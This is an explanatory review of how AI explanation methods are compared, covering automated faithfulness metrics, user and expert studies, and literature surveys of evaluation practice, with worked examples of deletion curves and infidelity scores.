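# Comparing AI explanation methods: automated metrics, user studies and expert studies

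## What is compared when explanation methods are compared

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make AI models understandable to people. It mainly produces explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model, and usually one of its outputs, and explain that output or the model's general behaviour in terms a person can follow. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found 312 papers that introduced such a method at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Researchers don't agree on how to decide which of two methods is better. Some compute scores without human participants, some test what ordinary people can do with the explanations, and some trust only experiments with professionals doing their own work.

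The need to decide comes up in everyday practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues trained a neural network on seven facts about criminal defendants, including age, prior offences, time spent in jail, sex and race. The network predicts whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. They applied two popular methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, to one high-risk prediction. Both produce feature attributions, which score each input feature's influence on the output. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, fits a simple linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the scores. KernelSHAP computes Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the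 payoff. The two methods gave different scores. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference, because seven features allow only 128 combinations, so KernelSHAP could cover them all, and the researchers gave LIME enough samples that adding more no longer changed its scores.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of disagreeing explanations, drawn from six methods, and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 33% of answers, participants cited the method's theory or how recent its paper was. In 32%, they chose the explanation that matched their intuition, and in 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data. None of these reasons involved checking what the network did. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, two proposed settling them with a measurement.

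Two attributions can also differ without either being mistaken. Take a model that computes 3x + y, and an input with x = 1 and y = 10. The plain gradient method measures how fast the output changes with each feature, so x scores 3 and y scores 1. A variant, Gradient × Input, multiplies those slopes by the input values, so x scores 3 and y scores 10, which puts y first. A method that uses a reference point, such as a typical case with x = 0 and y = 9, divides the difference between the two outputs (13 − 9 = 4) between the features. This gives x a score of 3 and y a score of 1, which puts x first again. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from such differences that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That is true, but comparison is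 still useful, because once the question is fixed, an attribution can answer it well or badly.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attributions, the most common kind of explanation, score each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. When the input is an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels, called a saliency map. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, it might state that a defendant with five prior offences would have been rated low risk with only two. Concept-based explanations describe what a model responds to in terms of familiar ideas, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. Rules state conditions under which the model gives a certain output. Free-text explanations are sentences in ordinary language, and a language model can write them about its own answers.

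The boundaries between kinds of explanation are loose. Nauta and colleagues sort explanations into 14 formats but give counterfactuals no category of their own, because a counterfactual answers a different question but can take the form of a rule, a text or a heatmap. Explanations of different kinds are also harder to compare than explanations of the same kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask how anyone would weigh a model that relies on few features against one that relies on few typical examples, a question that counting the features and examples does not answer.

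### Why there is usually no answer key

A classifier can be graded by comparing its predictions with known labels, but there is no equivalent list of a model's real reasons against which to grade an explanation. Engineers can read every weight in a network, but the weights do not directly show whether, for example, prior offences mattered more than age. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people cannot supply the list either, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation is true of the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use proxies, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies may capture different aspects of the truth. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023)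 concludes that the measures themselves need testing before anyone uses them to test explanations.

There are substitutes for the missing key. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) lists three:

- The researcher builds a transparent model, whose workings anyone can read, and checks the explanations against it. Success there need not carry over to a large neural network.

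- People mark the parts of an input that they consider important, for example the region of a photograph that shows the dog. Jacovi and Goldberg reject such labels as a test of truth to the model, because they record what the model *should* have used.

- The researcher generates synthetic data and so knows which features determine the label. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, warn that even a highly accurate model may have found some other route to the right answer.

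*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types that made the same predictions, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the two models' three highest-scoring features differed, and in 8.0% they had none in common. In one example, sex is among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a tree-based model that makes the same prediction. If the attributions are right, the models use the data differently, so an answer key based on the data alone could not be right for both.

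### Correctness and plausibility

Suppose an attribution gives race the highest score for a defendant whom the network rates as high risk. A reader can ask whether the network is right about the defendant, whether the explanation is true of the network, and whether the explanation looks reasonable. These are separate questions, and the reader can answer only the last by looking at the explanation. An alarming explanation like this one may accurately describe a bad model that relies on race, or it may be false, in which case the model may be sound.

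Correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility, or coherence, is how well the explanation fits what people already believe. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a recidivism prediction and its explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but incorrect may be the worst case, since nothing in it prompts the judge to check. Free-text explanations are especially likely to mislead in this way. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes language models' explanations of their own answers as plausible by default, and suggests that training on human preferences may work against correctness.

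*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is the standard demonstration that visual inspection is not enough to judge an explanation. It compared saliency maps produced by several methods for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no classifier or training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps and often traced the object that the classifier had named. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" readily assumes that the outline shows why the classifier chose that label.

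Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all. In one test they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals, stayed almost the same when the weights became random. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one, the signs of the scores became scrambled almost at once, but the bird remained visible.

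The verdict on Guided Backpropagation is open to dispute. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that when an image holds a single centred object, a trained and a random network may both respond to that object, so similar maps prove little about the method. They built tasks without this flaw. In one, they cut away the lower half of some handwritten digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one determine the label. On these tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps did change with the model, and they highlighted the right object. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method for explaining a model must depend on the model, and their results do not show that judging maps by eye is reliable.

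### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the classification of evaluations that most later work uses. Its levels differ in who takes part and how real the task is.

*Application-grounded* evaluation, or an expert study, tests whether domain experts do their real task, or a close copy of it, better with the explanation. For example, the experts may be doctors making diagnoses. *Human-grounded* evaluation, or a user study, keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it so that lay people can take part. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they use an explanation to predict the model's output for a given input, and score a point for matching the model even when it is wrong. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no participants. It uses a formula, here called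 an automated metric, as a stand-in for quality, such as the length of the explanation or the drop in the model's output when the highest-scoring features are deleted.

Doshi-Velez and Kim treated these levels as complementary. They wanted results from real tasks to guide the design of simplified ones, and they considered automated metrics most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the kind of model being evaluated. They also accepted metrics when a method is still immature or a human experiment would be unethical.

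### Measured is not the same as automated

Whether an evaluation involves people and whether it measures anything are independent questions, which together give four cases. Writers on the subject often use "quantitative" as if it meant "without people". For instance, Nauta and colleagues mention formal comparison between methods as an advantage of quantitative evaluation in a passage that argues for leaving users out. But an experiment that counts each participant's correct predictions is also quantitative, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe having people choose between two explanations as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative".

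| | Measured | Anecdotal |
|---|---|---|
| **With participants** | 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions from heatmaps, and the score is the share they get right (Baer and colleagues) | A practitioner dismisses an explanation because it "seems unlikely that all features contributed" (Krishna and colleagues) |
| **Without participants** | A program computes how far saliency maps change when the network's weights become random (Adebayo and colleagues) | A paper prints a few heatmaps that look convincing, perhaps the best of many (Nauta and colleagues) |

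Material can move from the right-hand column to the left. The practitioner's remark is an anecdote by itself, and it became part of a measurement when Krishna and colleagues sorted all such remarks by theme and counted them. The counts measure how practitioners choose between explanations, but they don't show which explanation was true of the network.

### What a measurement needs, and what a comparison needs

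A measurement can be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) takes three reliability checks from measurement theory: whether a second run agrees with the first, whether subsets of the data within a test agree with each other, and whether different raters agree. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its user wants to measure, and a reliable measurement can have no validity at all.

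The randomisation test can mislead when people use it to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) examines the version that measures the structural similarity of two maps, A and B, and counts low similarity after randomisation as a good result. The similarity index contains the factor (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Pure noise therefore gets an excellent score every time, even though it explains nothing. The test may still expose a method that ignores the model, but a better score does not mean that an explanation is more accurate.

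Human measures have the same weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that come with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what the model relied on. Decision quality would therefore measure how useful the system is, but not whether its explanations are correct.

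A fair comparison of two explanation methods changes only the method. The model must be the same, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. Attribution methods must also explain the same output and use the same units as features and the same reference point, because all three affect the scores. The inputs and the task must match too, since Guided Backpropagation failed on ordinary photographs but passed on Yona and Greenfeld's paired ones. Finally, both methods must be evaluated on the same measure, because one method's correctness can't be compared with another's effect on users' decisions.

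The comparison also needs a baseline, something that ought to do badly or that sets a standard to reach. For saliency maps, edge detectors and noise serve as baselines. In experiments with people, the baseline is usually no explanation or a placebo, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. For expert studies, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a more demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task.

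Finally, the result needs a stated uncertainty. Baer and colleagues divided their 200 participants among four levels of explanation correctness, about 50 people to each. Their comparison between fully correct and 85% correct explanations was inconclusive. The result is compatible with no difference or with a modest one that groups of 50 were too small to detect, but a table showing only averages would still have ranked one level above the other.

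## How explanation methods are evaluated in practice

Researchers who introduce an explanation method usually publish some evidence that it works, and several literature reviews have counted the kinds of evidence they use. In computer science, the share of papers that include a test on people is 22% in one review, 11% in another and 0.7% in a third. Much of the difference arises because the reviews included different papers and used different definitions of an evaluation.

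Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve conferences for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability" and found 606 papers. They excluded workshop papers, tutorials and papers unrelated to explaining a machine-learning model. This left 361 papers, of which 312 introduced a new method. They read the main text of each paper, but not its appendices, and noted how the explanations had been evaluated. They did not count scores for the model itself, such as its accuracy.

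Of the 312 papers, 33% presented only anecdotal evidence. A quantitative evaluation was included in 58%, and a user study, with experts or lay people, in 22%. Since only 67% of the papers went beyond anecdotal evidence, at least 13% must have included both a quantitative evaluation and a user study.

Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly, but the share with a user study stayed near 20%. Older reviews found less evaluation of any kind. Nunes and Jannach, for example, looked at 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 that presented an explanation technique or tool, and only 21% contained an evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues caution that their higher figures may partly reflect the conferences they chose.

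Some authors justified not measuring anything by arguing that their model was simple enough for people to read directly, or by offering mathematical theory instead. But even a transparent model can grow too large for anyone to follow, as the computer scientist Zachary Lipton has pointed out, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest holding such models to the same standards as any other explanation.

### What researchers measure

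A quantitative evaluation does not always test whether an explanation accurately describes the model. Nauta and colleagues sorted the measurements into twelve properties, including correctness, coherence (plausibility) and compactness (the size of the explanation). Most papers with a quantitative evaluation covered one or two properties. Seventy-three papers covered exactly one, often coherence.

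Coherence and output-completeness were the two most common properties overall, ahead of correctness. Output-completeness is how far the explanation accounts for the model's output. A researcher can test it by giving the model only the words of a text that the explanation highlights and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

To measure coherence without participants, researchers usually compare the explanation with one they expected, such as a hand-drawn outline of the object in a photograph. This comparison does not test correctness, so the 58% overstates how often researchers checked their explanations against the model.

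Tests of correctness may have become more common since then. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They give the years as 2023 and 2024, although their results also include ICLR 2025. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each paper instead of reading the papers themselves. According to the model's answers, 56% of papers claimed an experiment on faithfulness (correctness), but they did not ask it to judge whether those experiments were sound.

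They checked the model's accuracy by answering 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, and agreed with it on 22 of them (88%). Because they checked only 25 of more than 12,000 answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

The same language model found a user study in 11% of the papers and new evaluation metrics in 17%. The check of 25 answers barely tests the 11% figure, because the model answered twenty questions per paper and only one or two of the 25 answers would be expected to concern user studies. Errors also matter more for something rare. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers that had none, about two fifths of the user studies it reported would be mistakes. The share stayed between 9% and 11% across the six conference editions, but a consistent error would also produce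 a steady share.

Tests with domain experts are much rarer than tests with people in general. Nauta and colleagues report that 22% of 312 papers (about 69) had a user study, and 23% of those (about 16, or 5% of all the papers) involved experts.

Later literature does not always report correctly what such percentages measure. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) reports that 23% of the research used domain experts, which would make expert studies more common than user studies overall. It also cites a 2018 review by Adadi and Berrada as finding that 5% of studies included an empirical evaluation, meaning one with people. Nauta and colleagues instead describe the 5% as papers that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance, which does not require participants.

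The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, for phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in titles and abstracts, and found 18,254 papers from the past decade. A second search kept only the 253 papers that also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". The researchers describe these papers as claiming human explainability. Three people scored each paper and set 16 aside as off topic. In 128 of the remaining 237, the method had been tested on people.

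The "fewer than 1%" in the title comes from dividing those 128 papers by all 18,254, which gives 0.7%. About half of the papers that made the claim tested it (54% of the 237 on-topic papers, or 51% of the original 253). The paper also gives 56% in one place, which fits neither denominator. The 0.7% is meant to show how rare human testing is across the literature, while the 54% shows how often authors who mention human evaluation or feedback in an abstract tested their own method on people.

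The 0.7% is probably too low. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and the calculation assumes that none of them contains a test on people. The second search also left out the word "study", so it would miss a paper whose abstract describes its test only as a "user study". If one in twenty of the unread papers had such a test, the overall share would be 5.6%, eight times the published figure. Suh and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Their reply reasonably supports the claim that human tests are uncommon, but it doesn't support the specific figure in the title.

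It is also unclear how many of the 18,254 papers needed a test on people. Some scientists use explanations to make discoveries about nature, which other specialists can check directly. Suh and colleagues accept this exception and believe it covers a small minority of papers, but they did not count them.

They rejected 109 of the on-topic papers, some because the authors considered their method explainable by design, and others because the authors had used data from people to train the model or had compared explanations with labels that people had written earlier. In the latter cases, people contributed to the work, but nobody tested whether a person could understand or use the result. Acceptance does not guarantee a good test either, since 13 of the 128 accepted papers did not report how many people took part.

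### Cancer imaging

Medical researchers rely much more on people and much less on metrics to evaluate explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explanation methods to scans such as mammograms, CT and MRI. It found that 193 of them (52%) validated the explanations in some way.

Of the 193 studies, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 combined several approaches, 10 used quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanations with clinical knowledge. (These add up to 196 because some studies fall into more than one category.) The combined approaches usually included feedback from experts, so at least 28% of all 371 studies consulted people, and possibly as many as 48%, compared with 11% and 22% at computer science conferences.

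However, the validation in these studies was expert consultation, not an expert study. It used interviews, surveys and usability tests, mainly to assess whether the explanations matched the way clinicians reason. This measures plausibility, not correctness or any effect on diagnoses.

The few quantitative evaluations are no stronger. Their most common metrics included the area under the curve, which measures how well a classifier separates classes, such as malignant and benign cases. Fotopoulos and colleagues observe that these metrics mostly assess the model's predictions rather than its explanations. Nauta and colleagues would have excluded such metrics from their count.

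Validation also varied with the type of scan. About 77% of mammography studies and 72% of ultrasound studies reported some validation, compared with 45% for CT and 43% for MRI. The review covers only radiology, so it leaves out skin photographs and microscope images of tissue.

### Counterfactual explanations and human-computer interaction

None of these reviews gives the share of counterfactual methods that researchers have tested on people. Nauta and colleagues do not treat counterfactuals as a separate category, so their percentages cannot be broken down that way. Their catalogue of automated metrics does allow a partial count. Among the 361 papers in the wider sample, it lists ten that used a metric designed for counterfactuals:

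- Eight measured how much of the input the counterfactual changes, on the assumption that smaller changes are better.

- Three checked whether the altered input still resembles real data. A loan applicant who is 25 years old with 30 years of work experience would fail.

- Two estimated how hard it would be for a person to make the suggested change.

Some papers used more than one of these metrics. Only the last one concerns whether the explanation is useful to the person who receives it, and those two papers calculated usefulness without asking anyone.

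Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use technology, is also missing from the counts. The conferences that Nauta and colleagues searched publish mainly on artificial intelligence, data mining and the web. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues, but they left those venues out and give no figure. Suh and colleagues did not exclude them from their Scopus search, but they don't split the results by venue, so readers can't tell whether papers with human tests appear mainly at conferences such as CHI, a leading venue in the field. The figures from AI conferences therefore probably understate how much explanation research as a whole tests on people.

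### What practitioners do

Published papers describe how researchers evaluate new methods, but people who apply existing methods also have to decide whether to believe the output. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, about 70% of them at universities, who had used explanation methods on trained models. They asked each respondent about a recent project and allowed several answers to most questions.

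To check whether their explanations were correct, 15 of the 34 compared them with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks that suited their subject, 12 used a quantitative metric and 4 ran a user study. Eight did not check. Five of these assumed that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and three were not sure.

Comparison with expert knowledge, the most popular check, again measures plausibility. Fifteen respondents said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem in their project. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) also write in their manifesto on open problems in the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, that it is still unclear how explanation methods should be evaluated.

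Evidence also had only a modest influence on which methods respondents chose. Eighteen chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents said the method had helped them significantly or moderately.

These answers are only weak evidence that explanations are useful in ways that formal tests miss. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations helpful may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. With only 34 respondents, one person's answer changes a result by about three percentage points.

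### The counts compared

| Source and sample | Years | Denominator | Tested on people | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues, new methods at twelve conferences | 2014–2020 | 312 papers | 22%, including about 5% with domain experts | 58% quantitative, 33% anecdotes only |
| Nauta and colleagues, wider sample from the same conferences | 2014–2020 | 361 papers | No figure for counterfactuals | 10 papers with a metric designed for counterfactuals |
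| Suh and colleagues, all papers matching the keywords | Past decade | 18,254 papers | 0.7%, probably an undercount | None |
| Suh and colleagues, papers that also mention human evaluation | Past decade | 237 on-topic papers | 54% (51% of all 253) | None |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 2023–2025 | 617 papers | 11% | 56% claim a faithfulness test |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language) | 2025 | 79 and 108 papers | 19% and 20% | 62% and 55% claim a faithfulness test |
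| Fotopoulos and colleagues, cancer imaging | 2017–2024 | 371 studies | 28% to 48%, mostly expert opinion | 48% no validation, 3% quantitative metrics |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, survey | Published 2026 | 34 people | 12% | 35% used a metric, 24% did not check |

The reported rates of user studies differ partly because the surveys cover different venues. Using the same questions and language model throughout, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies almost twice as often at CVPR and ACL as at the three machine-learning conferences. The sample of Nauta and colleagues includes both CVPR and ACL, so the drop from their 22% to the later 11% is poor evidence that researchers have become less willing to test explanations on people.

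The rules for including papers matter at least as much. If a hydrologist applies SHAP to a flood model and mentions explainable AI in the abstract, Suh and colleagues would count her paper in their denominator, but Nauta and colleagues would leave it out of their 312 because it introduces no new method. Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded studies that mention explainability without describing how they achieved it, which probably raises the share with some validation. About 19% of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample concern mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal workings of a network. Much of that work aims to understand the network rather than help a particular user, so a user study may add little.

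The reviews also disagree about what counts as an evaluation. If a researcher compares heatmaps with tumour outlines that radiologists drew beforehand, Nauta and colleagues count this as a quantitative evaluation of coherence, but Suh and colleagues don't count it as a human evaluation, because nobody looked at the heatmaps. If radiologists look at the heatmaps and say they make sense, the study falls into the largest category in the cancer-imaging review, even though nobody has measured whether the heatmaps help with diagnosis.

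## The case for automated metrics

Supporters of automated metrics mainly want to know whether an explanation is true of the model, and they doubt that people can judge this. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "car" because of the road in it. An explanation that highlights the road is correct, but many evaluations compare explanations with a box that a person has drawn around the car, so they score it below a false explanation that highlights the car. The paper concludes that "a human-dependent metric cannot evaluate the correctness of an explanation", and that leaving people out of the evaluation is fairer to the classifier.

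### Why people may be poor judges

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues argue that people prefer explanations close to their expectations, even when other methods describe the network better. In their example, a network recognises a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the blank area in the middle of the digit. Occlusion, which blanks out one pixel at a time and records the change in output, did not. A viewer might well prefer the Integrated Gradients map, because an empty middle is a good sign of a zero.

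Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels in the order that each map ranked them. At first, removing pixels in Occlusion's order changed the output more, but after about 20 pixels, Integrated Gradients' order did. They interpret this to mean that Occlusion describes single pixels better and Integrated Gradients describes groups of pixels better, which nobody could have seen from the maps.

Nauta and colleagues cite this argument against user studies in general, but Ancona and colleagues were writing about researchers who inspect maps. The argument applies equally to participants who rate explanations, but less to forward simulation, where an explanation that only looks familiar should not raise anyone's score.

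A second argument is that human judgement confuses the model's errors with the explanation's, as could happen with the attribution that gave race the highest score. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Unifying VXAI* with heatmaps for a picture of a bird. The heatmap may highlight the bird or the background, and in either case the model may be sound or flawed. A viewer who trusts maps that look sensible is right in only one of these four cases. Removing the highlighted pixels and rerunning the model gives evidence about the explanation without anyone having to decide what a sensible model would do.

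Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, object more broadly to relying on intuition. They want researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They consider measurement essential for this because nobody can inspect enough pictures to cover all the models, inputs and settings that matter. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also calls for testable claims, and adds that these need predictable effects when someone intervenes on the model and clear criteria for success or failure. Neither requirement rules out studies with human participants. Leavitt and Morcos even list the shortage of controlled experiments on people among the field's problems, so their argument for measurement doesn't support leaving people out.

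### Repetition and scale

Anyone who runs the same metric on the same model and data, with the same settings and random seed, should get the same number. Results from studies with people are harder to reproduce. Nauta and colleagues quote a complaint that user study results are "rarely replicable or even comparable", and Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the participant's cultural background. Nauta and colleagues also report ethical objections to the online platforms where researchers recruit participants, which critics describe as largely unregulated and low-paying.

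The number of possible comparisons is another obstacle. Most explanation methods have settings, such as the number of samples or the reference input, and small changes to them can produce thousands of different explanations. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 methods using 8 datasets and 4 models. A full grid of that size has 416 combinations, and testing each on 50 people, the group size that Baer and colleagues used, would take 20,800 participants.

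Researchers could use metrics to discard weak methods and recruit participants only for the few that remain. Nauta and colleagues cite work in human-computer interaction that supports this order, because a user study early in design can lead researchers to reject a good idea or promote a poor one. They also suggest making a metric's score part of a model's training, so that the model learns to be easier to explain. A user study could not serve this purpose, because training requires a score after every step.

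### Deletion and insertion

The best-known automated metrics test an explanation's ranking of features by removing those features. For the deletion metric, Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels from an image in order, from highest-ranked to lowest, and record the probability that the model still assigns to its original answer. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the probability falls quickly. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better.

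With n features, let y₀ be the original output and yₖ the output after removing the top k. The trapezoid rule gives

area = (1/n) × [(y₀ + y₁)/2 + (y₁ + y₂)/2 + … + (yₙ₋₁ + yₙ)/2].

Suppose a model outputs 0.90 on an input with four features, and removing a feature means setting it to zero. Method A ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4, and method B ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4.

| Number removed | Removed under A | Output | Removed under B | Output |
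|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.90 | none | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.20 | 1, 3 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.10 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | all | 0.05 | all | 0.05 |

For A, the area is ¼ × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.075) = 0.294. For B, it is ¼ × (0.85 + 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.075) = 0.419. Method A scores better, and the difference comes entirely from the first two removals, since both methods have removed the same three features by the third step. The curve also shows how many removals it takes to change the model's decision. If the model outputs "yes" above 0.50, the decision changes after one removal with A's ranking and after two with B's.

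The insertion metric instead starts from an image with no detail and adds pixels in order of rank, and a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a heavily blurred image because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. For deletion, they use a constant colour rather than a blur because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

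*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion's first steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also finds that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, so the choice between them can affect which method scores best.

A removal metric may also favour methods that work by removal. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside these metrics, hides random parts of an image, records the model's output for each version, and gives high scores to pixels whose presence goes with a high output. RISE's good results on tests that also hide pixels are therefore not very surprising. They may still be correct, but they are weaker evidence than a good result on an unrelated test.

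### Removing features and retraining

A model that has only seen ordinary photographs may respond strangely to one full of grey holes. In that case, the output could fall because the picture looks odd rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, a procedure by Hooker and colleagues, deals with this by training a new model on inputs that already have the holes:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test input.
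2. In each input, replace the highest-scoring features, for example the top 10%, with an uninformative value such as the average.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data, and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the features, and with features chosen at random.

The score at each share t is accuracy(original model) − accuracy(model retrained without the top t). A good explanation should produce a larger drop than random removal does.

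The drawback, as Nauta and colleagues point out, is that ROAR no longer tests the original model. Suppose a dataset contains both age and year of birth, and the original model uses only age. A correct explanation gives age the whole score. But once ROAR removes age, the new model can learn the same thing from year of birth, so accuracy barely falls and the correct explanation looks poor. ROAR measures whether the highlighted features hold information that is unavailable elsewhere in the data, rather than whether the original model relied on them.

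Others keep the original model and replace the missing features with realistic values. Nauta and colleagues describe one approach that produces these values with a generative model and another that draws them from the original data.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who work with text often remove all the highlighted words at once. The ERASER benchmark for language models, from 2020, made two such scores popular. If f is the model's output for its predicted label, x is the full text and r is the highlighted part, then

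comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the highlighted words. A sufficiency value near zero is good because it means the highlighted words alone are enough to produce the output.

For example, a model might rate a film review as positive with probability 0.95, and an explanation might highlight only the word "superb". If the model gives 0.90 to "superb" alone, sufficiency is 0.05, which is good. But if the review also calls the film "moving", removing "superb" may lower the probability only to 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.10, which is poor, because the explanation omits a word that supports the prediction just as well, an omission that the sufficiency score does not reveal.

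Nauta and colleagues class tests like these as measures of output-completeness rather than correctness. They advise comparing the change in output with the change caused by removing random features, because almost any damage to an input can shift the output a little.

### Testing the size of the scores

Deletion curves depend only on the order of the features, not the size of their scores. In the four-feature example, scores of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 would account for every output in the table. For instance, removing features 1 and 3 lowers the output by 0.60, the sum of their scores. Scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 give the same ranking and so the same deletion area, but they predict that removing feature 1 lowers the output by 0.40, when it actually lowers it by 0.50.

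Ancona and colleagues built a test on this idea. An attribution satisfies what they call Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

sum of the scores in S = f(x) − f(x with S set to zero).

They proved that none of the methods they studied can satisfy this for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot capture how features act together. They therefore measured how close each method comes, by drawing 100 random sets of features for each input and each n and correlating the summed scores with the changes in output. Occlusion did best for very small sets and worse as the sets grew. It satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition, since its scores are the effects of removing one feature. A closely related metric, faithfulness correlation, also correlates summed scores with changes in output over random feature sets.

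Infidelity, a metric by Yeh and colleagues, uses squared error instead of correlation. The researcher subtracts a random change I from the input, uses the scores a to predict the effect, and averages the error over many such changes:

infidelity = average of [I·a − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

Here I·a multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the products. Lower infidelity is better. For the earlier model that computes 3x + y, the plain gradient's scores of 3 and 1 predict every change exactly, so infidelity is zero. Gradient × Input gave scores of 3 and 10 at x = 1 and y = 10. If y falls by 1, these scores predict that the output will fall by 10, but it falls by only 1, so the squared error is 81.

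The score of 10 correctly describes the effect of y dropping to zero, but the formula uses it as the effect of a one-unit change. A fair comparison requires converting the scores to the same scale before computing infidelity.

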